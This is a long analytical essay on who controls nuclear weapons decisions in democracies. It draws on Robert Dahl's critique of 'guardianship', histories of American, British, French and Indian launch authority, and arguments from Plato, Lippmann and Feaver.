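# Nuclear Guardianship and the Democratic Control of Catastrophic Technology

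## Who decides about nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. In democracies and dictatorships alike, a small number of people make the main decisions about these weapons. In his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the citizens of democracies had let these decisions pass to a form of rule he called guardianship.

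Guardianship is rule by a minority whom others hold to be specially qualified by knowledge and virtue, and who do not answer to the people they govern. Democracy, for the purposes of this dispute, is a procedure: citizens can choose the people who decide, can inform themselves about what those people do, and can remove them. Nothing in that procedure forbids citizens to hand a decision to a president or a general. Dahl's complaint concerned the terms, and he distinguished authority that citizens delegate, and can take back, from authority that they have alienated, because they can no longer judge it or revoke it. (Some people also use "nuclear guardianship" for the long-term care of radioactive waste, which is a separate subject.)

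Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. First use means using nuclear weapons before the enemy does, and a second strike is retaliation after the enemy has used them. To deter a nuclear attack, a government therefore has to persuade its enemy that somebody will still be alive, in contact with the forces and entitled to order retaliation after the first warheads land. Many of the procedures and systems for authorizing a launch exist for that reason.

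Control of nuclear weapons involves at least four decisions: whether to build them, how many and which kinds to have, when to threaten their use, and when to launch them. The time available for these decisions varies widely. A president warned of incoming missiles has minutes to decide, while a bomb programme takes years, so a legislature could debate it. In *Governing the Bomb*, a comparison of eight nuclear-armed states published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Born, Gill and Hänggi (2010) warn against looking only at who launches the weapons, because some oversight is possible at every stage of a weapon's life.

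### The decision to build

Franklin Roosevelt approved work toward an atomic bomb in October 1941 and confined policy questions to six men: himself, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Congress voted about two billion dollars for what became the Manhattan Project, but only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace as vice-president in 1945, learned of the project only when he became president on Roosevelt's death that April.

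Some Manhattan Project scientists wanted a say in what happened to their work. Mallard's *Quand l'expertise se heurte au pouvoir souverain*, a study of American nuclear expertise between 1945 and 1953, recounts how staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago circulated a report with three requests, none of which was met. They wanted the government to explode the bomb in a desert before international observers, the army to give up its control of scientific information, and military work in nuclear science to be banned after the war.

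On 8 January 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers, meeting as a secret cabinet committee called GEN 163, authorised work on a British atomic bomb. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision. Parliament learned of the work sixteen months later, on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told the House of Commons in answer to a question that the government was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons. Asked for more detail, he said that giving it would not be in the public interest. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

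The American decision on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, involved more people and more disagreement. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The eight advisers who met that October under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against it. Six of them wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned it even more strongly. Truman then referred the question to a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 they met Truman for about seven minutes and recommended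 that he proceed, though Lilienthal had serious doubts. Truman announced the same day that he had ordered the work to continue.

This case does not fit a view of nuclear policy as simply government by experts. The experts who knew most about the weapon advised against it, and Truman, an elected politician, overruled them. Mallard finds that the scientists around Oppenheimer held a near monopoly on official reports about the control of nuclear science throughout Truman's presidency, yet this did not give them control of the policy. Voters had elected Truman in 1948 and could vote his party out in 1952, as they did. But the advisers' report remained secret until the 1970s, so voters could not weigh its reasons while they still mattered.

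Later nuclear powers followed a similar course. Charles de Gaulle did not consult parliament when he launched France's weapons programme in 1958, and a small circle within the executive decided on India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998. Born and colleagues find that in all eight countries they studied, relatively few people made and initially drove the decision to acquire the bomb. In some countries, including Britain and the United States, others gained influence only after the weapons existed.

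### How many weapons, and what citizens may know about them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American nuclear programme from the army to a commission of five civilians chosen by the president. The commission took over research, production and custody of the bombs, and under section 6 the president could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Section 10 created a new category of secret, restricted data, which covered all information about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power, unless the commission chose to release it. Unlike ordinary military secrets, restricted data was secret without an official deciding to classify it, so in principle a physicist with no government connection could produce some in her own work. As Mallard notes, section 10 also barred exchanges of technical information that could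 help develop industrial uses of nuclear science, and Congress relaxed it only in 1954.

Secrecy this broad directly affects the second of the four decisions. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, but the government withheld these figures from the public at the time, so nobody outside a small official circle could argue that the number was too high or too low. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, an opinion piece critical of nuclear deterrence, adds that records of nuclear choices often stay closed for decades and sometimes permanently.

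Legislatures have their best chance to influence nuclear weapons decisions through funding. The US Congress controls the nuclear weapons budget and has its own research staff. The British Parliament could refuse the funds but very rarely uses that power over defence, and mostly audits decisions after ministers have made them. French deputies vote on the annual defence budget and on five-year procurement programmes that include the nuclear arsenal. Born and colleagues report that the Indian government hides the cost of its arsenal and does not list warheads and delivery systems separately in the defence budget. Official doctrine commits India to a minimum deterrent, but in practice the scientists and the military, who have their own interests at stake, have decided how many weapons that requires.

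### When to threaten

A president can threaten to use nuclear weapons without an appropriation from Congress, and even close allies have failed to get a binding say in whether the United States uses them. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told a press conference that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under "active consideration". The US Air Force had begun delivering bombers and atomic bomb casings to Britain, and Attlee flew to Washington to seek a written promise that the president would consult him first. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the limited commitments that followed. Truman would put in writing only his desire to keep the prime minister informed. In 1958 Dwight Eisenhower accepted a formal procedure for joint decisions with Britain, with the reservation that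 consultation would depend on the circumstances. In 1962 the American and British governments told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits".

The executive also sets declaratory policy, the government's standing threat to use nuclear weapons. American policy is to consider using them only in extreme cases, when the vital interests of the country or of its allies and partners are at stake. It does not rule out first use. India and China have both declared that they will not use nuclear weapons first.

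### How the launch decision came to one person

Truman had little part in the order that led to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, briefed him on 25 April 1945, Groves's memorandum treated the use of the bomb against Japan as settled. Groves also drafted the order. Stimson and Marshall approved it, and on 25 July the army sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. It named four possible target cities and authorized the use of further bombs as they became ready. Knight-Boyle concludes that Truman inherited the assumptions behind the bombing and did not initiate the order, but could have stopped it. Groves later described the president's role as one of noninterference.

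Truman took control of the decision on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when Groves reported in a memorandum that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on it by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." According to Wallace's diary, Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The army held the bombs until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred them to the civilian commission. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed in July 1948 to return custody to the armed forces, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to choose the moment. The bombs then had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. In September 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defence officials, adopted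 NSC-30, a paper that left the president to decide on the use of atomic weapons in war when he judged a decision necessary. This is the origin of sole authority, the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent.

The rule began as a restraint on generals, but its defenders now justify it mainly by the need for speed. This shift began in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union acquired the means to attack with little warning. Eisenhower responded with predelegation, which gives officers advance authority to launch in case the leadership is dead or out of reach. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. The public knew nothing of this. In January 1961 national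 security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Kennedy left the instructions in place. Until 1968, the standing orders also provided for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which had attacked. Lyndon Johnson removed much of this in October 1968, after every adviser at the meeting recommended changes. The last formal predelegation that researchers have found lapsed in 1992. It let the commander of North American air defence use low-yield weapons over American or Canadian territory under severe restrictions. Missile submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside until about 1997. These dates come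 from declassified papers, and much of the record remains closed.

### How a launch is ordered today

The US Defense Department told Congress in November 2024 that the president remains the sole authority for nuclear use. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, and Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, have since also described the decision as the president's alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, the president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, neither can overrule the order, and no legal barrier prevents first use apart from the laws of armed conflict. Several bills now before Congress would restrict first use.

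The system was designed for a case in which the military alerts the president to an incoming missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the launches, warning centres assess the data, and officers bring the president into a conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Because assessment and the launch procedure take up part of that time, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide stays nearby with a satchel containing a book of prepared strike options, though the president may also wait or ask for a different plan. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card. The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons.

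The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters. Launch crews compare its authentication codes with those in their safes. Land-based missiles could launch within about two minutes, and submarine missiles in about fifteen. Five crews of two officers oversee each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. If two crews turn their keys, the missiles launch even if the other six officers refuse, and nobody can recall them.

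A president could also start the process with no attack under way. The order would pass through the same command centre, but officers would have time to question whether it was lawful. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president starting a nuclear war on a whim was among the least likely scenarios. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a study of all nine nuclear-armed states, found that sources disagree about whether the order has to pass through the secretary of defense, but that the secretary has no veto in either case. The safeguard against a reckless but lawful order is therefore the judgement and persuasiveness of the people around the president.

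In Britain only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Because the country has a tradition of collective government, the prime minister would probably meet senior ministers first if time allowed, but no rule requires this. Two officers authenticate the order at the Northwood headquarters outside London, and pairs of people authenticate it again at each later stage. On the submarine, the captain and the executive officer open the safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger. The prime minister may name up to three deputies who would inherit the decision, and the government keeps their names secret.

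Since 1972 each prime minister has also written four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. Lewis and Tertrais list the options that officials have offered in the past: retaliate, do not retaliate, do whatever seems most reasonable, or place the submarine under allied command. Born and colleagues record no predelegation to the British military, but a letter that leaves the choice to the commander comes very close to it. The public cannot know whether a serving prime minister has written such a letter. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command had standing authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could reach no political authority.

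The French president also decides alone, with no duty to consult anyone, an arrangement nicknamed "nuclear monarchy". The head of the president's personal military staff would confirm the order with his own code, and the chief of the defence staff would make sure that the forces carried it out exactly as the president gave it. A separate security chain, which usually includes a special unit of the gendarmerie reporting to the defence minister's office, checks each step. If the president dies, the president of the Senate takes over. France also has secret emergency arrangements, and according to some reports each president may appoint a further authority of last resort, whose identity is not public.

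India's formal arrangements appear more collective. Only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, a group of senior ministers led by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use, but the armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine reserves the ultimate decision to the prime minister alone. The national security adviser links the council to the Strategic Forces Command and may in practice be needed for a launch. India has no statutory line of succession to the prime minister. Officials have said that alternative chains of command exist for retaliation, but not who is in them.

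### What parliaments and courts can do

All eight countries in the SIPRI comparison give formal power over nuclear weapons to a head of state or government, and none leaves the decision to use them solely to the military. Born and colleagues judge the US Congress the strongest of the legislatures, with real power over money and legislation but no comparable role in doctrine, deployment or use. The British, French and Indian parliaments can debate nuclear policy and exercise some general control over budgets, while those of China, Israel and Pakistan can do very little. Most legislators also lack independent expertise, and secrecy laws often prevent them from seeking it. Members of Russia's Duma, for example, may examine the annual armaments programme but in effect may not show it to outside experts.

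Courts have even less influence. The study describes their role as marginal to non-existent. British citizens have brought several legal challenges to their government's nuclear policy, with little success, and litigants who cannot obtain the facts have little evidence to present. Protest has had more effect. As many as 400,000 people joined a demonstration against British nuclear policy in 1983, and Born and colleagues credit the movements of those years with pushing governments towards arms control agreements, though they do not try to separate that influence from other causes.

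Surprisingly, the 2010 study of eight countries found no clear link between a country's type of government and the quality of its nuclear governance. China, a one-party state, kept a fairly small arsenal and promised not to use it first. The United States, which the study considers the most open of the eight, took part in a vast arms race and made no such promise. This finding depends on counting governance as good when it contributes to non-proliferation, disarmament and a lower chance of nuclear use. A government can meet that standard and still tell its citizens nothing. China has also greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2010. The study is more definite about accountability, finding a "clear and widespread deficit" of democratic governance across the eight countries, including the democracies.

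## The case for leaving nuclear decisions to a few

Many defenders of these arrangements accept that only a few people take part in nuclear decisions and argue that this is right, partly for reasons much older than nuclear weapons.

### Ruling as a skill

In the *Republic*, a dialogue from fourth-century BC Athens, Plato has his teacher Socrates argue that a guardian should be sharp-sighted rather than blind. A painter can look at a model, but rulers who do not know what justice and goodness really are have nothing to look to when they make laws, so they are in effect blind. A city should therefore choose as guardians the people who have this knowledge, provided that they match everyone else in experience and virtue. Socrates wants rulers who love truth, care little for money and do not fear death.

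Adeimantus, another speaker, objects that most people who spend their lives on philosophy turn into cranks, and that even the best of them are useless to society. Socrates replies with a story about a ship. Its owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, has poor eyesight and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise whoever is best at persuading or forcing the owner to give them control, and call him a navigator. The true pilot has to study the seasons, the winds and the stars, and the sailors call him a useless stargazer.

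In Plato's analogy of the ship, the owner stands for the people of Athens and the sailors for its politicians. Plato objects less to the owner's ignorance than to a contest for power that rewards persuasion and ignores the ability to steer. He adds that a sick man goes to the doctor's door, and that people who need governing should likewise go to someone who knows how to govern.

The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons because the subject is technically difficult and a mistake could do great harm. Someone has to judge whether a warning of attack is real and whether enough submarines would survive one. Voters can reverse a bad tax policy after the next election, but nobody can recall a launched missile. The comparison with a pilot is incomplete, however, because a pilot knows how to reach a port but the passengers have usually chosen which one. Plato believed his guardians would also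 know where the ship ought to go, a claim Dahl rejected.

### An ill-informed and changeable public

Twentieth-century writers who distrusted public control of foreign policy based their case more on claims about what ordinary citizens know than on a theory of the good. The best known was the American journalist Walter Lippmann. As Holsti (1992) recounts in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, a survey of American research, Lippmann argued in two books of the 1920s that most people are too busy earning a living to follow distant events, and that they act on pictures in their heads that may bear little relation to the world abroad. He had studied the *New York Times*'s coverage of the Russian revolution from 1917 to 1920 and doubted that newspapers could correct those pictures.

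By 1955, in *The Public Philosophy*, Lippmann thought the public dangerous as well as ignorant. He wrote that governments usually knew the wiser course but mass opinion kept them from taking it, making them too pacifist in peace and too warlike in war. He called mass opinion "a dangerous master of decision when the stakes are life and death". He described successful democratic politicians as "insecure and intimidated men" who care whether a proposal is popular rather than whether it is good, much like Plato's sailors. He proposed giving the executive stronger powers in foreign affairs.

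The political scientist Gabriel Almond reached a similar conclusion from opinion polls, which had become systematic only in the 1930s. In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950) he argued that unstable public moods were perhaps the gravest general problem facing policymakers. In 1956 he told the National War College that the public was often "apathetic when it should be concerned, and panicky when it should be calm". Philip Converse, working with surveys from the late 1950s and early 1960s, found that ordinary people's opinions on one issue were only weakly related to their opinions on another. The views of candidates for Congress were much more coherent, although on any given issue they too changed within a few years. The historian Thomas Bailey wondered in 1948 whether an effective foreign policy might require the executive to mislead the public deliberately.

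Later research seriously weakened the claim about moods. Caspary (1970), in *The "Mood Theory"*, objected that Almond relied heavily on a single survey question about the most important issue of the day. Across a wider set of questions, Caspary found strong and stable support for an active American role abroad. John Mueller showed in 1973 that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as battle deaths mounted. Deaths are a crude but understandable basis for judging a war. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro then examined more than 6,000 questions that American pollsters had asked since the 1930s, almost a fifth of them more than once. Using a 6 percent difference between surveys as the threshold for change, they found opinion on foreign policy as stable as opinion on domestic policy. Quick shifts in opinion were nearly always responses to events such as wars and crises.

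None of these researchers found that the public was well informed, and Holsti treats its thin knowledge of foreign affairs as beyond dispute. The guardians' case is right on that point but wrong to claim that citizens change their minds at random. Lippmann himself came to regard the public as more enlightened than Lyndon Johnson's administration during the Vietnam War. Still, polls taken months or years apart cannot show how people would react in a nuclear crisis that lasted for hours.

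### Why officials kept the question closed

American officials also worried about the public. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked for a formal study of whether the United States would use atomic weapons in a war and who would authorise it. He raised the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would do so on their own initiative. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, an entry on the website President and the Bomb, cites his request as evidence that the president's authority was still far from obvious.

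The National Security Council answered Royall with NSC-30, which left the decision to the president. The draft, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, explained why officials refused to decide anything else in advance. It argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, so a rule made beforehand might prove disastrous. A debate might also lead Soviet leaders to think that the United States would hold back, which could provoke the aggression that American policy aimed to prevent, and it would alarm Western Europeans who relied on the bomb for their security. The draft also warned that a debate would put a moral question to the American people before they could see what was at stake. If the public was to decide at all, the paper argued, it should do so in an actual emergency.

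The drafters worried that a debate would make the country look hesitant, but one of their colleagues expected the public to be too eager. In his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) warned that public opinion might force the president to use atomic weapons against his will, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. If he was right, insulating the president from the public could prevent a nuclear attack. Truman himself was reluctant. According to a CrimeReads article, he repeatedly said that he had ordered the use of the bomb once and never wanted to do it again, often when discussing military control of the weapons. When David Lilienthal assured him that the Atomic Energy Commission did not want to use them either, Truman replied that this was why he believed in a civilian commission.

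Postponing every decision was also risky. Hickerson, director of the State Department's Office of European Affairs, warned at the time that the president might have to choose within a few hours, under great pressure, with incomplete planning and information, and without considering everything that mattered.

### Always and never

Practitioners now rest their case mainly on what the weapons require. Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has studied American civil-military relations for more than thirty years. His testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), described an "always/never dilemma" at the centre of nuclear command.

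The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. If an enemy thinks a well-planned first strike would leave American weapons unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The government therefore pays for robust communications and trains every level of command to work under terrible conditions. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, writes that Cold War planners had to allow for a missile from a submarine off the east coast hitting Washington as little as five or six minutes after launch.

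The "never" requirement comes from the damage even one mistaken or unauthorised explosion could do, especially if it set off an escalating war. Sensors in American warheads block detonation unless they detect the exact sequence of physical effects that intended use would produce, such as spin and changes in altitude, so dropping or bumping a warhead should not set it off. Permissive action links, which are locks built into the weapons, keep them inert until someone enters the right code.

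Measures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can conflict with measures that ensure the weapons can be used in retaliation. A lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a legitimate retaliation if an attack kills the people who hold the codes. Giving the codes and the authority to more officers solves that problem but raises the chance that one of them will launch without permission or by mistake in the confusion of battle.

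Predelegation is the clearest example, and Feaver and Geers set out the arguments on both sides in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017). Orders given in advance cost almost nothing, keep retaliation lawful and can be as narrow as the president likes. But a commander who must act after losing all contact with the president needs everything required to issue a valid order. The system then depends on his integrity, because no lock can stop him and the crews below him cannot tell whether he is following his instructions. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch. In 1957 one of them, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Feaver and Geers therefore add civilian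 control as a third requirement, which can conflict with the other two.

Tighter rules do not always help. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which leaders restrict subordinates so heavily that the subordinates struggle to do their jobs. The subordinates then find workarounds that the leaders may not know about or fully understand.

Outsiders have good reason to be careful, because the details that determine how the system works are secret, and a change that looks safe could leave the forces unusable in a crisis and tempt an enemy to attack. Feaver advised Congress to show great caution before legislating any particular fix, but he still saw a role for it. He credited members of Congress with pressing for permissive action links, and he recommended spending money on systems that would give a president more time to think.

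He also told the senators that there is no single best balance between the two requirements, so it takes more than engineering knowledge to decide how much risk of an unauthorised launch to accept in return for surer retaliation. The dilemma concerns weapons already in service, so it gives no reason for a small group to decide whether to build a bomb or how many to have.

### Control by an elected executive

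Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 1994 to 2001, defends presidential control as a form of democratic control. In a working democracy, voters choose the executive directly, as in the United States and France, or through a parliament, as in Britain and India. He therefore considers an elected executive part of the democratic system, even when it shuts out parliament and public debate. All democracies reserve some military decisions to the executive.

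Slocombe thinks civilian control covers both halves of Feaver's dilemma. A president loses control if an order never reaches the submarines or if a general fires without asking. Slocombe also thinks democracies have an advantage over dictatorships in an emergency, because the law settles who takes over if the leader dies and others will accept the successor as legitimate. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that some might call the president's sole authority maximum civilian control over maximum military lethality.

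Congress adds a second democratic check. It has repeatedly resisted plans for a nuclear weapon designed to destroy deeply buried targets, and it has required the executive to review its nuclear strategy and report the results. Slocombe acknowledges that this power is limited. When he wrote, only a handful of officers and even fewer civilians knew the full details of the main war plan, and administrations briefed the armed services committees on the president's nuclear directive without giving them the document. He also concedes that no country has acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate. But he thinks more debate would not necessarily have meant fewer weapons, because in the United States public alarm about supposed "gaps" with the Soviet Union pushed governments to build more than they might otherwise have thought necessary.

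Slocombe observes that nobody has any experience of using nuclear weapons in war, apart from the two bombings of 1945. Soldiers normally know much more about combat than the civilians in charge of them, but the gap is smaller for nuclear war because everyone is working almost entirely from theory. This weakens the comparison with Plato's pilot, whose claim to the helm rests partly on experience at sea.

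### Does paying for an arsenal amount to consent to its use?

Slocombe's account contains a reply to the charge of guardianship. Citizens elect the president, and their representatives approve the money for the weapons, so citizens have delegated nuclear decisions and can take them back.

This reply has some force. The main purpose of a nuclear arsenal is to threaten, so a legislator who keeps funding missile submarines should expect the government to threaten to use them. Voters who dislike the policy can support a candidate who promises a smaller force or a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They also delegate other military decisions without seeing the plans, since no government publishes its invasion plans for public approval.

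Delegation, however, requires citizens to understand the terms. A vote to fund a submarine does not decide what its missiles will be aimed at, whether the president may fire first, or who may give the order if the president is dead. American taxpayers in the 1960s paid for bombers and missiles but could not consent to the standing orders for an automatic attack on both the Soviet Union and China, because they did not know about those orders. Feaver and Geers point out that presidential delegations of authority are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and that the nuclear ones never did. Slocombe calls public debate "a necessary condition of democratic control" and wants governments to publish enough for that debate to be informed. But he accepts secrecy for many operational plans, which contain much of what citizens would need to know to consent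 to the use of the weapons.

Citizens must also be able to take the authority back. In a conventional war they often have time to do so. The Americans in Mueller's study turned against the wars in Korea and Vietnam as deaths mounted, and they could vote accordingly. A nuclear war might be over within a day. Voters can influence in advance who will hold the power to launch and what policy that person declares, but no election can undo a launch. NSC-30 held that the people should decide, if at all, in an actual emergency, but they would have no chance to do so in an emergency that lasts minutes.

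The argument from elections and budgets therefore works best for the size and cost of an arsenal whose existence is already public. It is much weaker for a launch, because voters have at most agreed to let a particular person use judgement, under plans that voters have not seen.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Defenders of the present system can point to its results. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. They can argue that if the small groups in charge were reckless or incompetent, there would have been a nuclear war by now.

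The record of 81 years without nuclear use is evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but it is consistent with a risk far higher than most people would accept. Assume, for simplicity, that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year. If it were 5 percent, the chance of 81 years without use would be less than 2 percent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. If it were 1 percent, the chance would be about 44 percent, so the record would not be surprising. Yet a risk of 1 percent a year implies a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear attack over the next century.

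The record also does not show what prevented nuclear use. Slocombe calls it "remarkable" that the world got through the Cold War without it, and leaves the reason to historians. Leaders may have held back because they feared retaliation, as deterrence theory predicts, or because the weapons appalled them, as they seem to have appalled Truman. The world may also have been lucky that its accidents and false alarms ended well. All three explanations are consistent with 81 years without nuclear use. Feaver thinks that improvements to the command system may have helped to prevent disaster, but he also told the Senate that there had been "far too many close calls".

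A few episodes help distinguish between these explanations. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use it again before then, though the country was also at peace and had few bombs. In the Korean War, the public did not force the president to use atomic weapons, even though tens of thousands of Americans died. Allen had thought the public might do so in a future war.

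No nuclear-armed country lets many people decide whether to use its weapons, so we have no comparison that could show whether control by a few explains why none have been used in war since 1945. The record also cannot show that elections made such control safe, because the Soviet Union and China, whose leaders were not freely elected, did not use nuclear weapons either. The American record includes years when several generals and admirals could have launched nuclear weapons without asking the president.

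## Dahl's argument against guardians

Robert Dahl had been writing about atomic energy for more than thirty years when *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* appeared. In 1951 he and Ralph S. Brown Jr. published *Domestic Control of Atomic Energy*, a short study for the Social Science Research Council. In November 1953, amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, he edited a collection of essays on the impact of atomic energy and wrote the opening essay, *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*.

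Dahl thought it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy policy. He was comparing it with how democracies actually make other policy. In passages that the arms control analyst Michael Krepon reprinted in *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), Dahl wrote that a relatively small number of people determine most policy in the countries the West calls democratic. He considered atomic energy worse because secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader ever had. The secret debate over the hydrogen bomb had begun only about four years earlier.

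"Secrecy or no", Dahl wrote, atomic energy seemed to present choices that most people could neither understand nor control. He called the control of these choices "a kind of indigestible element in the operation of American democratic politics". He acknowledged that elite control might be "a passing adjustment to a novel situation" by a healthy democracy. But he suspected that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of problems for which democratic procedures were rather unsuitable and democratic theory had no rational answer.

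By 1985 the adjustment had lasted another thirty-two years. That March, Dahl presented the core of his new book as a lecture in Santiago, Chile, then under military dictatorship, and published the lecture as *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He tested the idea of guardianship on nuclear weapons because he thought that probably no other area of policy supported it better. If the case for guardians fails there, it is unlikely to succeed for taxes or schools.

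Dahl took the idea of guardianship seriously. He found it in Plato, in Confucius, and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as a vanguard with special knowledge of the laws of history. Corrupt and brutal regimes had often used it as an excuse, but he did not think this refuted it, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their abuses.

### Handing over authority without knowing the terms

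In a passage of the book that Foreign Policy In Focus reprinted, Dahl argued that when most citizens lack even the knowledge they would need to set safe terms for delegation, they have alienated control over their own lives, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". He did not object to delegation itself.

Citizens can delegate safely while knowing much less than the expert. A patient who agrees to surgery need not know how to operate, but she should know what the operation is for, roughly how dangerous it is, and that she can refuse it. Dahl used a similar example in *On Democracy* (1998), a later and more general book. He wrote that it may be reasonable to follow a doctor's recommendation, but that this does not give the doctor the power to decide whether the patient will have the treatment. Voters who don't know the targets or the conditions for a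 launch are in a weaker position than the patient.

Dahl treated alienation as a matter of degree. He thought modern democratic countries usually combine democracy with rule by merit, and that citizens lose more of their freedom the more authority they alienate. His wording about nuclear weapons is puzzling, however, because he wrote that Americans had "turned over" these decisions to a small group and also that they might be unable to recapture "a control that in fact we have never had". People cannot turn over control they never had. The history supports the second phrase better than the first, because Roosevelt confined atomic policy to six men from the start and voters had not controlled it before then. Alienated authority is therefore best understood here as a continuing condition, which can exist even if citizens never surrendered control.

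### Five moral questions

Dahl's first objection to guardians is that nuclear policy requires moral choices as well as technical knowledge. If it were purely technical, citizens might lose little by leaving it to technicians. He drew on *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter that the US Catholic bishops issued in 1983, and on the arguments it provoked. He noted that even the letter's harshest critics accepted that decisions about nuclear weapons require moral as well as instrumental judgements.

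*Can a nuclear war be morally justified?* In a private letter to a publisher in 1956, President Eisenhower foresaw a time when war would mean both destroying the enemy and committing suicide, and when comparing the exact size of each side's forces would no longer matter. Dahl concluded that technical judgement plays only a small part in deciding whether to fight or prepare for such a war. The bishops could imagine no situation that would justify deliberately starting a nuclear war, on however small a scale. They found it harder to say how much risk of such a war a government may accept.

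*Is deterrence permissible?* Deterrence requires each side to convince the other that it would fight a nuclear war, even though fighting one would be wrong. Some opponents thought nuclear war would be so destructive that no risk of it was acceptable, so the United States should destroy its arsenal even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Defenders replied that unilateral disarmament would make war more likely or end in submission to the Soviet Union. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* quotes the bishops' "strictly conditional acceptance" of deterrence as a step toward disarmament. For Dahl, the answer depends on how likely each outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and whether a person cares more about reaching the best outcome or avoiding the worst.

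*When, if ever, should a government use the weapons?* The Catholic doctrine of just war requires a reasonable chance of success, harm proportionate to the good the war achieves, and no direct attacks on civilians. Anyone who believes that any nuclear use would probably escalate beyond control, and that all-out nuclear war is always wrong, has to reject first use. That conclusion depends on a factual estimate about escalation as well as a moral principle. Dahl also asked what purpose retaliation would serve after Soviet missiles had hit the United States. The bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones, so a government that followed them could threaten such retaliation only as a bluff.

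On the question of which targets are permissible, Dahl listed military forces, command centres, industry and transport, and cities, roughly in order of how badly an attack on each would offend most people's conscience. But he thought these categories were largely artificial. The main Soviet command centre, for example, was Moscow, which is also a city. In war games that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, the planners chose only military targets, but the simulated attacks still killed between 10 and 15 million people.

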